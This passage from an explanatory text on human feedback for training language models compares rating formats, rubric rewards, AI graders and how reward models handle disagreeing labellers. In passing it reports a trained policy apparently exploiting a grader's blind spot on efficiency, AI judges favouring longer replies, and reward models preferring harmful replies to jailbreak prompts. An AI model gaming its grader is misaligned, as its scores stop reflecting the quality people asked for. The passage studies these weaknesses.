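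| Overall rating | 3 out of 10 for A, 5 for B | The reason, and what a 5 means to this labeller | The labeller, who also decides how to use the scale |
| Score per criterion | A: accuracy 2, coverage 5. B: accuracy 6, coverage 3 | Any quality not on the list, and how much each one matters | Whoever sets the weights |
| Description of faults | A says fleas resist Comfortis, but the post says it works | How serious the fault is | Whoever later ranks the faults |

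The separate scores contain the most detail, but they don't show which summary the labeller prefers. If accuracy has a weight of w and coverage has a weight of 1 − w, A's total is 5 − 3w and B's is 3 + 3w, so B wins only if w is more than a third. A developer who gives accuracy a weight of 0.2 will record A as the winner, even though the labeller preferred B. Also asking for an overall score, as Stiennon and colleagues did for news summaries, would reveal the conflict.

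### Problems with marks out of ten

Ziegler and colleagues stopped using marks out of ten because labellers' scales differed and drifted. Such marks can produce the wrong winner even when labellers agree on which response is better. Suppose one labeller would give response A 6 and response B 7, and another would give A 8 and B 9. Both prefer B, but if the first marks only B and the second marks only A, A appears to win by 8 to 7.

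The researchers had to convert the marks to a common scale, which requires knowing each labeller's habits, and those habits drift over time. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both completions at the same time. Comparisons carry less information than numerical scores, but in the researchers' tests on artificial tasks they were almost as useful for training.

### Asking what is wrong

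Comparisons still require a trade-off. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that a labeller may be quite sure whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but often has to choose between summaries that each fail in some way. Honest labellers, including the researchers, found it hard to make these choices consistently. Careless labellers were also hard to spot quickly, because an odd choice could be defensible. Averaging more labels wouldn't remove all of these difficulties.

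The researchers suggested asking people to describe the problems with a summary, or to correct it. Asked about the imitation-trained model's summary of the beach post, one labeller might say its worst fault is that it leaves out the man's nerves, and another that it doesn't say the date is tomorrow. But if the developer shows each of them the other's answer and asks whether it is a fault at all, both will probably say yes. The developer can also easily catch an invented fault by checking the description against the post.

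The researchers proposed this but didn't test it. Some of the extra agreement would come from asking an easier question, since almost any detail missing from a 25-word summary could count as a fault. Two lists of faults also don't show which summary is better. Before the descriptions can produce a reward, someone still has to decide whether leaving out the nerves is worse than leaving out the day. Corrections come closer, because each one creates a pair in which the corrected version should win. But people don't always prefer it, as the shortened Reddit summaries showed.

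### The same replies rated singly and in pairs

Developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a CoMeDi workshop paper on whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the labellers or the format of the task.

Thirty-three computer science students judged 720 conversations from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two possible replies. For each conversation, two students rated both replies from 1 to 5. At a different time, the same two students saw the items in a new order and chose the better reply or neither. If they chose one, they said whether it was slightly or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

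To compare the formats, the researchers also worked out which reply each student's ratings favoured:

| Measure | Single ratings | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the original scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Both students have the same preference | 54% | 59% |
| The students prefer opposite replies | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa on the preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Scores at least 3 points apart | 9.8% | 13% |

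(For direct choices, the scores run from −2, for A much better, to +2, for B much better. A gap of 3 or more therefore means that the students had diverging preferences.)

Neither format has a clear advantage. When students chose directly between two replies, their preferences were more often identical but also more often opposite than when they rated the replies, because ratings allowed ties.

The format also affected what each student preferred. A student's ratings and direct choices gave the same preference only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when choosing directly. The items with large disagreements also changed with the format, and the overlap between the two sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends largely on the task and on who does the labelling.

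The evidence about format is weaker than this suggests, because nobody labelled the same items twice in the same format. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time when asked again, so some of the students' changes were probably ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency would also reduce the overlap between the two sets of disputed items, since with only two labellers, one person's slip can make an item look disputed. The overlap is still above the 0.11 to 0.15 expected if the sets were unrelated, so some items probably are harder to agree on.

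The study also doesn't show what happens when one group of people replaces another, because its alternative labellers were language models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models mostly agreed closely with each other, with kappas of 0.75 or higher, but agreed much less with the students. The items the models disagreed on hardly overlapped with those the students disagreed on (below 0.07). These models are now old and small, so the result is weak evidence about current AI labellers, but it does show that models can agree closely with each other without judging as people do.

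The researchers also tried combining the two formats, which made almost no difference to overall agreement. On the disputed items, Krippendorff's alpha rose from −0.69 to −0.11, from strong disagreement to roughly chance level, so adding a second format didn't reveal a right answer that the first had missed.

### Lawyers using choices and rubrics

Both of those formats ask for an overall judgement. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared overall choices with rubrics, using 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a private collection made by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting a closing checklist and finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 items for each task. Some items awarded points, and others deducted them for faults such as invented facts.

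Testing which method works better requires outputs whose quality is known without using either method. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write outputs at three quality levels by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences in quality realistic. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs.

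| Result | Overall choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level output wins | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Choices separated the levels better and took less than half the time. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the three levels come out in the intended order, makes the gap look larger because it pools many lawyers' judgements. An average of 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels for each task. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. So a rank correlation of 0.908 doesn't mean that individual lawyers were reliable.

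The lawyers often disagreed. Two lawyers comparing the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level 55.3% of the time, and a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. These figures are about what one would expect if each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level. Two such lawyers would agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of cases, so there is little sign that the lawyers shared any further view about particular tasks. But they mostly saw different versions of the outputs, so the figures don't measure agreement about identical texts. The figures also can't be used to judge whether choices produce more agreement than rubrics, because the researchers calculated them only for choices.

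Length complicates the result. The higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, after replacing the lower-level output with a new one that was longer than the excellent output. Preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it:

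before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the equations gives an effect of 13.3 percentage points for length (L) and 7.0 for the other differences (Q), so length is associated with about two thirds of the original advantage. At equal length, the excellent output would win about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, and the rubric figure isn't corrected for length. Longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more, so the 13.3 points aren't necessarily bias.

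The rubrics did badly because both outputs got the same points on about three quarters of the comparisons on a single item. A rubric item might check whether a memo mentions a clause, for example, and a memo that only mentions it would pass along with one that analyses it well. The rubrics may therefore have measured something useful that differed little between these outputs. Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might do better, and point out that a rubric can show why an output lost. A lawyer who has to fix a draft needs that explanation more than a verdict on which output is better.

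### How a rubric becomes a reward

Rubrics have a practical advantage for training, because a language model can apply them to any number of completions. The policy writes a completion, an AI grader checks it against each rubric item, and a formula combines the results into a reward. That reward replaces the score from a reward model trained on people's choices.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, scores a completion by the share of the total weight it earns, as Shah and colleagues' clinical rubrics do, but adds penalties. An item that describes a fault has a negative weight, so meeting it lowers the score. Only the positive weights count towards the total. The score is kept between 0 and 1, so another mistake doesn't lower the score of a completion already at 0.

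The beach post shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a rubric has three items, and the grader applies them to the poster's own summary and the feedback-trained model's summary:

| Item | Poster's summary | Feedback-trained model | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the three-year relationship | yes | no | 4 | 4 |
| Mentions the bicycles | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Says the date is tomorrow | no | yes | 1 | 3 |
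| **Score with the original weights** | 4/7 = 57% | 3/7 = 43% | | |
| **Score with the new weights** | 4/9 = 44% | 5/9 = 56% | | |

The poster's summary wins when the last item has a weight of 1, ties at 2 and loses at 3. One argument for the higher weight is that advice to buy something online is useless if the date is tomorrow. Nobody disputes what either summary contains, so checking the items more carefully can't settle which weight is right.

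The choice of items matters as much. If the developer keeps the original weights but replaces the last item with "has no more than 25 words", the poster's summary wins by 71% to 29%.

The same thing happened in Yang and colleagues' data when GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics. Before deductions, the intermediate, good and excellent outputs averaged 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which is the intended order. Average deductions were 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, perhaps because longer outputs gave the grader more to penalise. This left final averages of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, with the excellent outputs last. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent outputs scored above intermediate ones from 37% to 83%.

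### Results of training on rubrics

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals and ten rubric items per goal from published papers. A copy of the original model graded the plans. An item counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of items met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words or had the wrong format. They added the word limit because longer plans had more chances to meet an item.

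They then asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time overall, but not in every respect:

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Investigates more soundly | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
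| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

An overall preference of 70% would have hidden the last two results. The general guidelines included efficiency in cost and effort, but the grader was apparently poor at judging it. During training, the grader's efficiency scores for the plans rose while a stronger model's scores fell. So including a criterion in the rubric isn't enough if the grader can't apply it.

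The experts also continued to disagree. They shared a general preference for the trained model, but there is little sign that they agreed about which particular plans were better. If each expert had independently preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, all three would have chosen it for about 34 of the 100 goals and all three rejected it for about 3. The actual numbers were 31 and 2.

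Rao and Callison-Burch trained a much smaller model to follow complicated instructions, using rubrics with about seven expert-written items each. Its average score on 81 test requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They had used those same requests to pick the best of ten saved versions, so this increase probably overstates the improvement. When a different AI grader scored new answers, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance.

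### How well AI graders match people

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested an AI grader on students' answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against a total of 27 yes-or-no items. Gemini 3 Flash matched the human verdicts on 78.0% of 819 answer-and-item pairs, and on 80.7% when given five marked examples. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 others wrong. How good 81% is depends on how often two chemistry graders would agree with each other, and on how many items nearly every student got right.

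Agreement was lower on which research plan was better. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the majority verdict of three leading models of the time had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' majority. The researchers regard automated grading as noisy for a single plan but useful on average. That may be enough to show that one model is better than another, but it is less reassuring for a developer who wants to use the grader to settle individual disputes between labellers.

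AI graders can also miss a fault consistently. On a set of artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model wrote the reference labels, so these figures don't show how well the grader agrees with people. Even so, a developer using such a grader for training should probably limit length separately, as Goel and colleagues did.

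Current models aren't necessarily better at using rubrics than at making overall choices. Yang and colleagues tested eight AI graders on the legal outputs, and all eight separated the levels better by choosing between two outputs than by scoring each against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level output in 89.0% of direct comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. However, always choosing the longer output would have picked the higher level 99.3% of the time, so the model's choices may partly reflect a preference for length.

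### Whether rubrics remove disagreement

Splitting "better" into specific questions reduces disagreement when the text contains the answers. Crowd workers in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, for example, agreed well on whether a summary contained a particular fact. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI models check research reports against 931 yes-or-no items. The models disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth. This is only rough support for the idea that concrete items produce more agreement, because depth isn't especially concrete and the researchers sorted the items by keyword.

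Vague items don't reduce disagreement. Answering "Is the analysis insightful?" requires the same kind of judgement as answering "Which analysis is better?" In Bentheim and colleagues' study, physicians didn't agree on which letters were better written, even though language and clarity had their own items. In Yang and colleagues' study, when several lawyers happened to score the same output with the rubric, their scores were only moderately reliable (0.442).

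A developer could remove the vague items, but this may also remove what matters most to the reader. If labellers only counted the details in each summary of the beach post, they could agree almost perfectly, but their scores wouldn't measure whether a stranger would understand the man's situation.

The rest of the disagreement shifts from the labellers to the people who write the rubric, who must decide how much each criterion counts. In Shah and colleagues' study, for example, clinicians wrote rubrics that often ranked the same notes differently. Giving every item the same weight is still a decision. If six of ten items concern thoroughness and one concerns cost, thoroughness counts six times as much as cost.

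Moving the disagreement into the choice of weights still has advantages. The developer makes the trade-off once, in writing, where a doctor or a user can object to it. If the developer has kept the verdict on each item, changing a weight only requires recalculating the scores, whereas revising overall choices may require new labels. The disadvantage is that one set of weights applies to everyone, including readers who would have chosen differently.

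The developer can check the weights by also collecting overall choices for a sample of the same completions. Suppose labellers accept all the item verdicts for the beach summaries, but most still prefer the summary with the lower score. Then either the weights are wrong for them or the rubric lacks something they care about, and the developer can ask them which.

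## What reward models do with labels that disagree

Labellers will disagree about some completions whichever format they use, but a standard reward model still gives each completion a single score. Suppose 55% of labellers prefer summary A of the beach post and 45% prefer summary B. A policy trained in the usual way can still write A nearly every time.

### How a narrow majority becomes a fixed habit

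The reward model can represent this split accurately. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted share of labellers who choose A is sigmoid(d), where d = r(A) − r(B). The average loss on this pair is:

loss = −0.55 log sigmoid(d) − 0.45 log sigmoid(−d)

The loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the vote, at sigmoid(d) = 0.55. This gives d = ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20, a small gap.

The policy then trains on the score minus β times the log ratio that penalises moving away from the starting model. At the best policy, A and B must earn the same reward after the penalty, because otherwise the policy could gain by shifting probability from one to the other. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

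π(A) / π(B) = [π_start(A) / π_start(B)] × e^(d/β)

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the best policy's probability of writing a response is proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. The odds of A over B are therefore multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards. Since d is ln(55/45), this equals (55/45)^(1/β). The Reddit project used a β of 0.05, which makes the exponent 20. If the starting model was equally likely to write A or B, the odds become about 55 to 1, and the policy writes A 98% of the time.

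| Labellers who prefer A | Score gap | Policy writes A, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 55% | 69% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 99.97% |

The policy reproduces the labellers' split only when β is 1. When β is 0.05, the result also depends heavily on who did the labelling. If 55% of all possible labellers prefer A, a random sample of 100 will give B a majority about 13% of the time, and the policy will favour B.

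The calculation assumes that the reward model can set these two scores freely and has enough labels to fit the 55%. It also assumes that training reaches the best policy, whereas developers usually stop earlier. The result depends on the starting odds too, so a starting model that was 55 times likelier to write B than A would end up equally likely to write either. The percentages are shares of the combined probability of A and B, though a real policy can write many other summaries. The scale of the scores matters as much as β, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

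A policy that wrote A 55% of the time would give fewer users the summary they prefer. If users have the same preferences as the labellers, always writing A gives 55% of them their preferred summary. Writing A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time does so for only 50.5% (0.55² + 0.45²), because the policy doesn't know which user prefers which summary. But under the 98% policy, the same 45% of people get the summary they don't prefer nearly every time. The policy would need information about the user to help them without making the others worse off.

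Training on majority labels widens the score gap between the two sides of a disagreement. Suppose many pairs split 55 to 45 for the same reason, and the developer asks three labellers about each pair and keeps only the majority choice. The side with 55% support then wins 57.5% of the labels. The score gap rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the policy's odds in favour of that side rise from 55:1 to about 410:1. With very large panels, that side wins every label. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so only early stopping or an added limit on the scores keeps the gap finite.

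Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four labels for each pair, using either every label or combined labels. On pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on every label gave the completion it preferred an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model trained on combined labels. Training on combined labels raised the average even on pairs that most labellers had called a tie, from 0.58 to 0.66.

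### Why the majority's favourite can lose

With three or more completions, the scores can also favour one that most people rank below another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when something affects labellers' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They call this *hidden context*. It might be who the labeller is, which criterion they applied or what mood they were in. They proved that the fitted scores then rank completions by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a completion beats the others. (The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century.)

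Suppose 60% of labellers rank three summaries A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Summary | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although 60% of labellers prefer A to B. Fitting the formula to these numbers puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, so the model predicts that 58% of labellers would choose B over A, when only 40% do. With a β of 0.05, a policy that starts out equally likely to write A or B would end up writing B about 450 times as often as A.

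Halpern and colleagues prove that the loss is smallest when each completion's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The model can't match all three votes with one score per summary, so it overstates B's chances against A and understates them against C, and the errors cancel in B's average. A completion's predicted average rises with its score, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average win rate.

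B isn't necessarily a bad choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable completions over divisive ones, and mention the usual complaint that it rewards blandness. A developer of a general assistant may well want the compromise. But few developers who collect comparisons realise they are choosing a voting rule, and small decisions about the data can change the winner:

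- If the developer first replaces each pair's labels with the majority choice, A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none. The scores then follow what Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins, and A comes first.
- If the model writes three more summaries that say the same as A in slightly different words, A's average win rate becomes 54% and B's 52%, so A wins. Labellers' opinions haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to completions with many near-duplicates, but it requires the developer to define how similar two texts are.
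- If the 60% who like A best falsely say that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives labellers a reason to misreport what they think.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a score for each completion that can be set independently of the others. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it only approximates the rule. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that some restricted models can even score one completion below another when every labeller prefers the first. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

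Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. It predicts which completion will win each comparison, then searches for a policy whose completions are preferred at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the example it would choose A, which beats both alternatives. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would produce each of the three some of the time. When A beats both alternatives, the minority who prefer B still never get it.

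None of these rules measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that the poorer students badly need. With invented numbers, if 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing it and 20% gain 50, showing it adds 9.2 points per user on average but loses the vote four to one. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer who needs to know how strongly people feel has to ask them. Even then, if the developer follows the strongest feelings, a small group with extreme views could outweigh everyone else.

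### What happens when two criteria share one score

In the same paper, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context in real preference data. In Anthropic's dataset, labellers judged half the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without marking which criterion applied to each comparison. They then tested the models on pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe, to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

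| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model lands between the others on both measures. It has learned a trade-off between helpfulness and harm that nobody chose.

The researchers built a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. Ranking replies by a score near the bottom of the range penalises any reply that does badly under one of the criteria. In the better version, this cut the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points. Predicting a range didn't help without this cautious ranking. The same model then preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard reward model did. The researchers tested only the reward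 models, all built on language models that are now old, and didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

### How reward models and AI judges treat disputed pairs

These results concern known or invented splits between labellers. Zhang and colleagues, who had traced diverging preferences mostly to differences in taste and unclear prompts, studied how reward models handle real disagreements. They trained models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Ideally, a model would give two completions similar scores when labellers are split and very different scores when they agree.

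One HelpSteer2 model was trained on combined labels to predict marks out of five. Its scores for the two completions in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 where labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most saw a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on the diverging pairs where labellers significantly preferred opposite completions. The researchers describe the gaps on disputed and agreed pairs as similar. That slightly overstates the result for this model, since 1.22 is about halfway between the figures for ties and agreed pairs. However, the gap was larger where labellers disagreed more sharply, when it should have been smaller.

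This is consistent with the derivation, in which a 55% vote produced a gap of only 0.20, because the derivation assumed that each completion's score could be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from features that many pairs share. If labellers prefer the longer answer in most pairs, the model will probably score a long answer well above a short one, even for a question where people are evenly divided.

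A second test asked whether the models could tell which pairs people would dispute. Its measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair ranks as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For standard reward models, the researchers treated a small score gap as a sign of dispute:

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
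|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each mark from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The standard models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every label. Two much larger public reward models were no better on MultiPref, at 0.494 and 0.400.

The last two rows are distributional reward models, which predict a spread of opinion. The mean-and-variance model represents each completion's score as a bell curve. A difference between two scores counts as a tie if it is under 0.5, a slight preference if it is from 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if it is larger. Suppose the average difference is 0. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of labellers will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that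 only 20% will call a tie and 23% will significantly prefer each side. A standard reward model would give a gap of 0 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

The best distributional models improved detection by about 0.16 on each dataset, but an AUROC of 0.648 means that the detector still ranks a pair labellers agreed on as more disputed than one they disagreed on about 35% of the time. It could help choose which pairs to send to more labellers, but using it to delete pairs would be risky. The mean-and-variance model predicted individual labels as well as the standard models, while the model with five probabilities was about 2 points less accurate than Bradley-Terry. An earlier version of the mean-and-variance method, based on Siththaranjan and colleagues' work, was much less accurate. That version used neither ties nor the strength of preferences,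 which suggests that both are worth collecting.

AI judges were just as decisive. Zhang and colleagues gave one the instructions from a widely used benchmark and counted how often it named a winner:

| Labellers' verdict | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

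The judge also favoured certain kinds of reply. When labellers disagreed about whether to answer or refuse a request from the harmlessness prompts, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave replies that covered several interpretations an average score of 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked for clarification 6.94. So even if a developer has told labellers to reward a clarifying question about a hospital letter, the judge could give the model a lower score for asking it. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may have changed.

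The researchers also used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to answer at all, and WildBench's judge preferred the response that answered every time. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. This makes the scores fairer, but developers then need a separate test of whether the model follows the intended policy on them.

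### Whether to filter out disagreement

If reward models handle disputed pairs badly, removing those pairs from the training data seems an obvious fix. Three projects bear on this, and each filtered something different:

| Project | What the researchers selected or removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Removed low-confidence labels, or labellers with low agreement | No improvement |
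| Gooding and Mansoor (2023) | Selected pairs by how much labellers agreed | A range of agreement worked best, and low agreement alone worst |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | Removed labels that conflicted with verified ones | Large improvement |

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from pairs of Reddit summaries with more than one label. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. The reward model trained on the set with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate on new pairs, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was clearly the least accurate. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summariser, the set with a spread of levels again led to the best results.

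They explain this by the difference in quality between the summaries. In one pair, all 22 labellers chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man. In another, about a road trip, the labellers split 11 to 11 between two reasonable summaries. Pairs like the first are easy to judge, and a model that sees only those may learn to recognise bad writing without learning what separates two decent summaries. But an 11–11 split has no majority to learn from, so training on it pushes the two summaries' scores together. A set made entirely of such pairs would train a poor reward model even if none of its labels were mistaken.

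Agreement also affected which qualities the reward models picked up. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with the expert ratings in *SummEval*. For relevance, or choosing the important content, the rank correlation was 0.74 when the training data had a spread of agreement levels and 0.51 when it had only high agreement. For factual consistency, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.75. This fits the earlier finding that people agree more about accuracy than about importance, so selecting for agreement would select pairs that differ in accuracy. But the figures look unstable, because the random set had a similar mix of agreement levels to the spread and still reached 0.69 for consistency.

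Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, seem to point the other way. They kept 26 million of 40 million pairs from public datasets. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave the reward model almost no improvement, whereas adding more filtered pairs kept improving it. They also observed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach the reward model spurious cues, such as text format. This could happen if labels for and against detail cancel out, leaving format as the most consistent difference between chosen and rejected completions. The researchers give no numbers for this observation and call it under-studied.

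Their filter seems to have mostly removed wrong labels rather than honest disagreement. More than 99% of the pairs contained prompts or completions written by language models, and many of the labels were automatic too. In the large-scale stage, the researchers checked labels against a reward model trained on human-verified data. The human verifiers followed written guidelines, could use search engines and AI tools, and prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs. Adding the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed raised the best model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of those labels had been wrong. But the benchmarks mostly reward clear answers, so the score doesn't show whether the filter also removed minority tastes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not capture these.

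The three results conflict less than they appear to. The Skywork project shows that removing wrong labels helps, and Gooding and Mansoor show that keeping only unanimous pairs can hurt. Stiennon and colleagues had already selected and coached their labellers, so removing the least confident labels may have discarded hard cases along with the remaining mistakes. How to handle opposite preferences remains unresolved, but the Skywork team found that describing the intended preference for each pair avoided the conflict and improved AI labelling. A developer could then keep both a label for "short" and a label for "detailed", as long as the reward model's input states which one each labeller was asked for.

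### What it costs to keep the disagreement

Collecting several labels for each pair shows where people disagree, but it is expensive. Liu, Zeng and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, three extra labels for each of 60,000 comparisons would add $18,000 to $126,000. A developer could instead collect several labels for only a sample of pairs, then train a distributional reward model on them to flag other pairs that people are likely to dispute.

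Recording who gave each label costs much less. Suppose everyone compares one short and one long summary, and the votes split evenly. Either nobody cares about length, or half strongly prefer short summaries and half strongly prefer long ones. If each person judges two such pairs, people who don't care will choose the same length twice only half the time, while people with a strong preference will nearly always do so. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of labeller, but one comparison is not. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues for comparing three completions instead of two when labellers differ in ways the data doesn't record.

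Another option is to ask which completions are acceptable instead of which is best. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 questions on topics such as religion and language. Each question had three answers and was judged by three people, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the questions, at least two people accepted more than one of the answers. The paper's example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed, so choosing one winner discards the other answer.

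The 79% figure doesn't show that people agreed on which answers were valid. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. A more telling result is that individuals accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements, which a forced choice would have hidden. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but the derivation suggests that if the reward were the share of people who accept an answer, two answers that everyone accepts would get the same score, and the policy would keep its starting mix of the two. The drawback is that training wouldn't favour a better answer over a merely adequate one if everyone accepted both.

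Distributional reward models represent the spread of labellers' opinions, but the developer must still decide how to use it. Ranking answers by the low end of their predicted scores protects people from answers they would strongly dislike, but it also favours answers that nobody likes very much. A developer could instead rank by the average score, or send divisive cases to a human reviewer.

Training a separate reward model for each group avoids averaging their preferences. In the 60–40 example, one model would rank A first and the other B. But someone has to decide which model serves which user, and each model has less data to learn from. Splitting 65,000 comparisons among four equal groups leaves about 16,000 for each. Demographic groups may also be a poor guide to what people want. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats groups' preferences as separate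 objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. Many policies can meet that condition, so the developer still has to choose among them.

A reward model can also take information about the user as an input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and bases both the reward and the policy on it. This can capture tastes that users would struggle to describe. But the model has little data about a new user, and a few careless choices could lead it to infer the wrong tastes.

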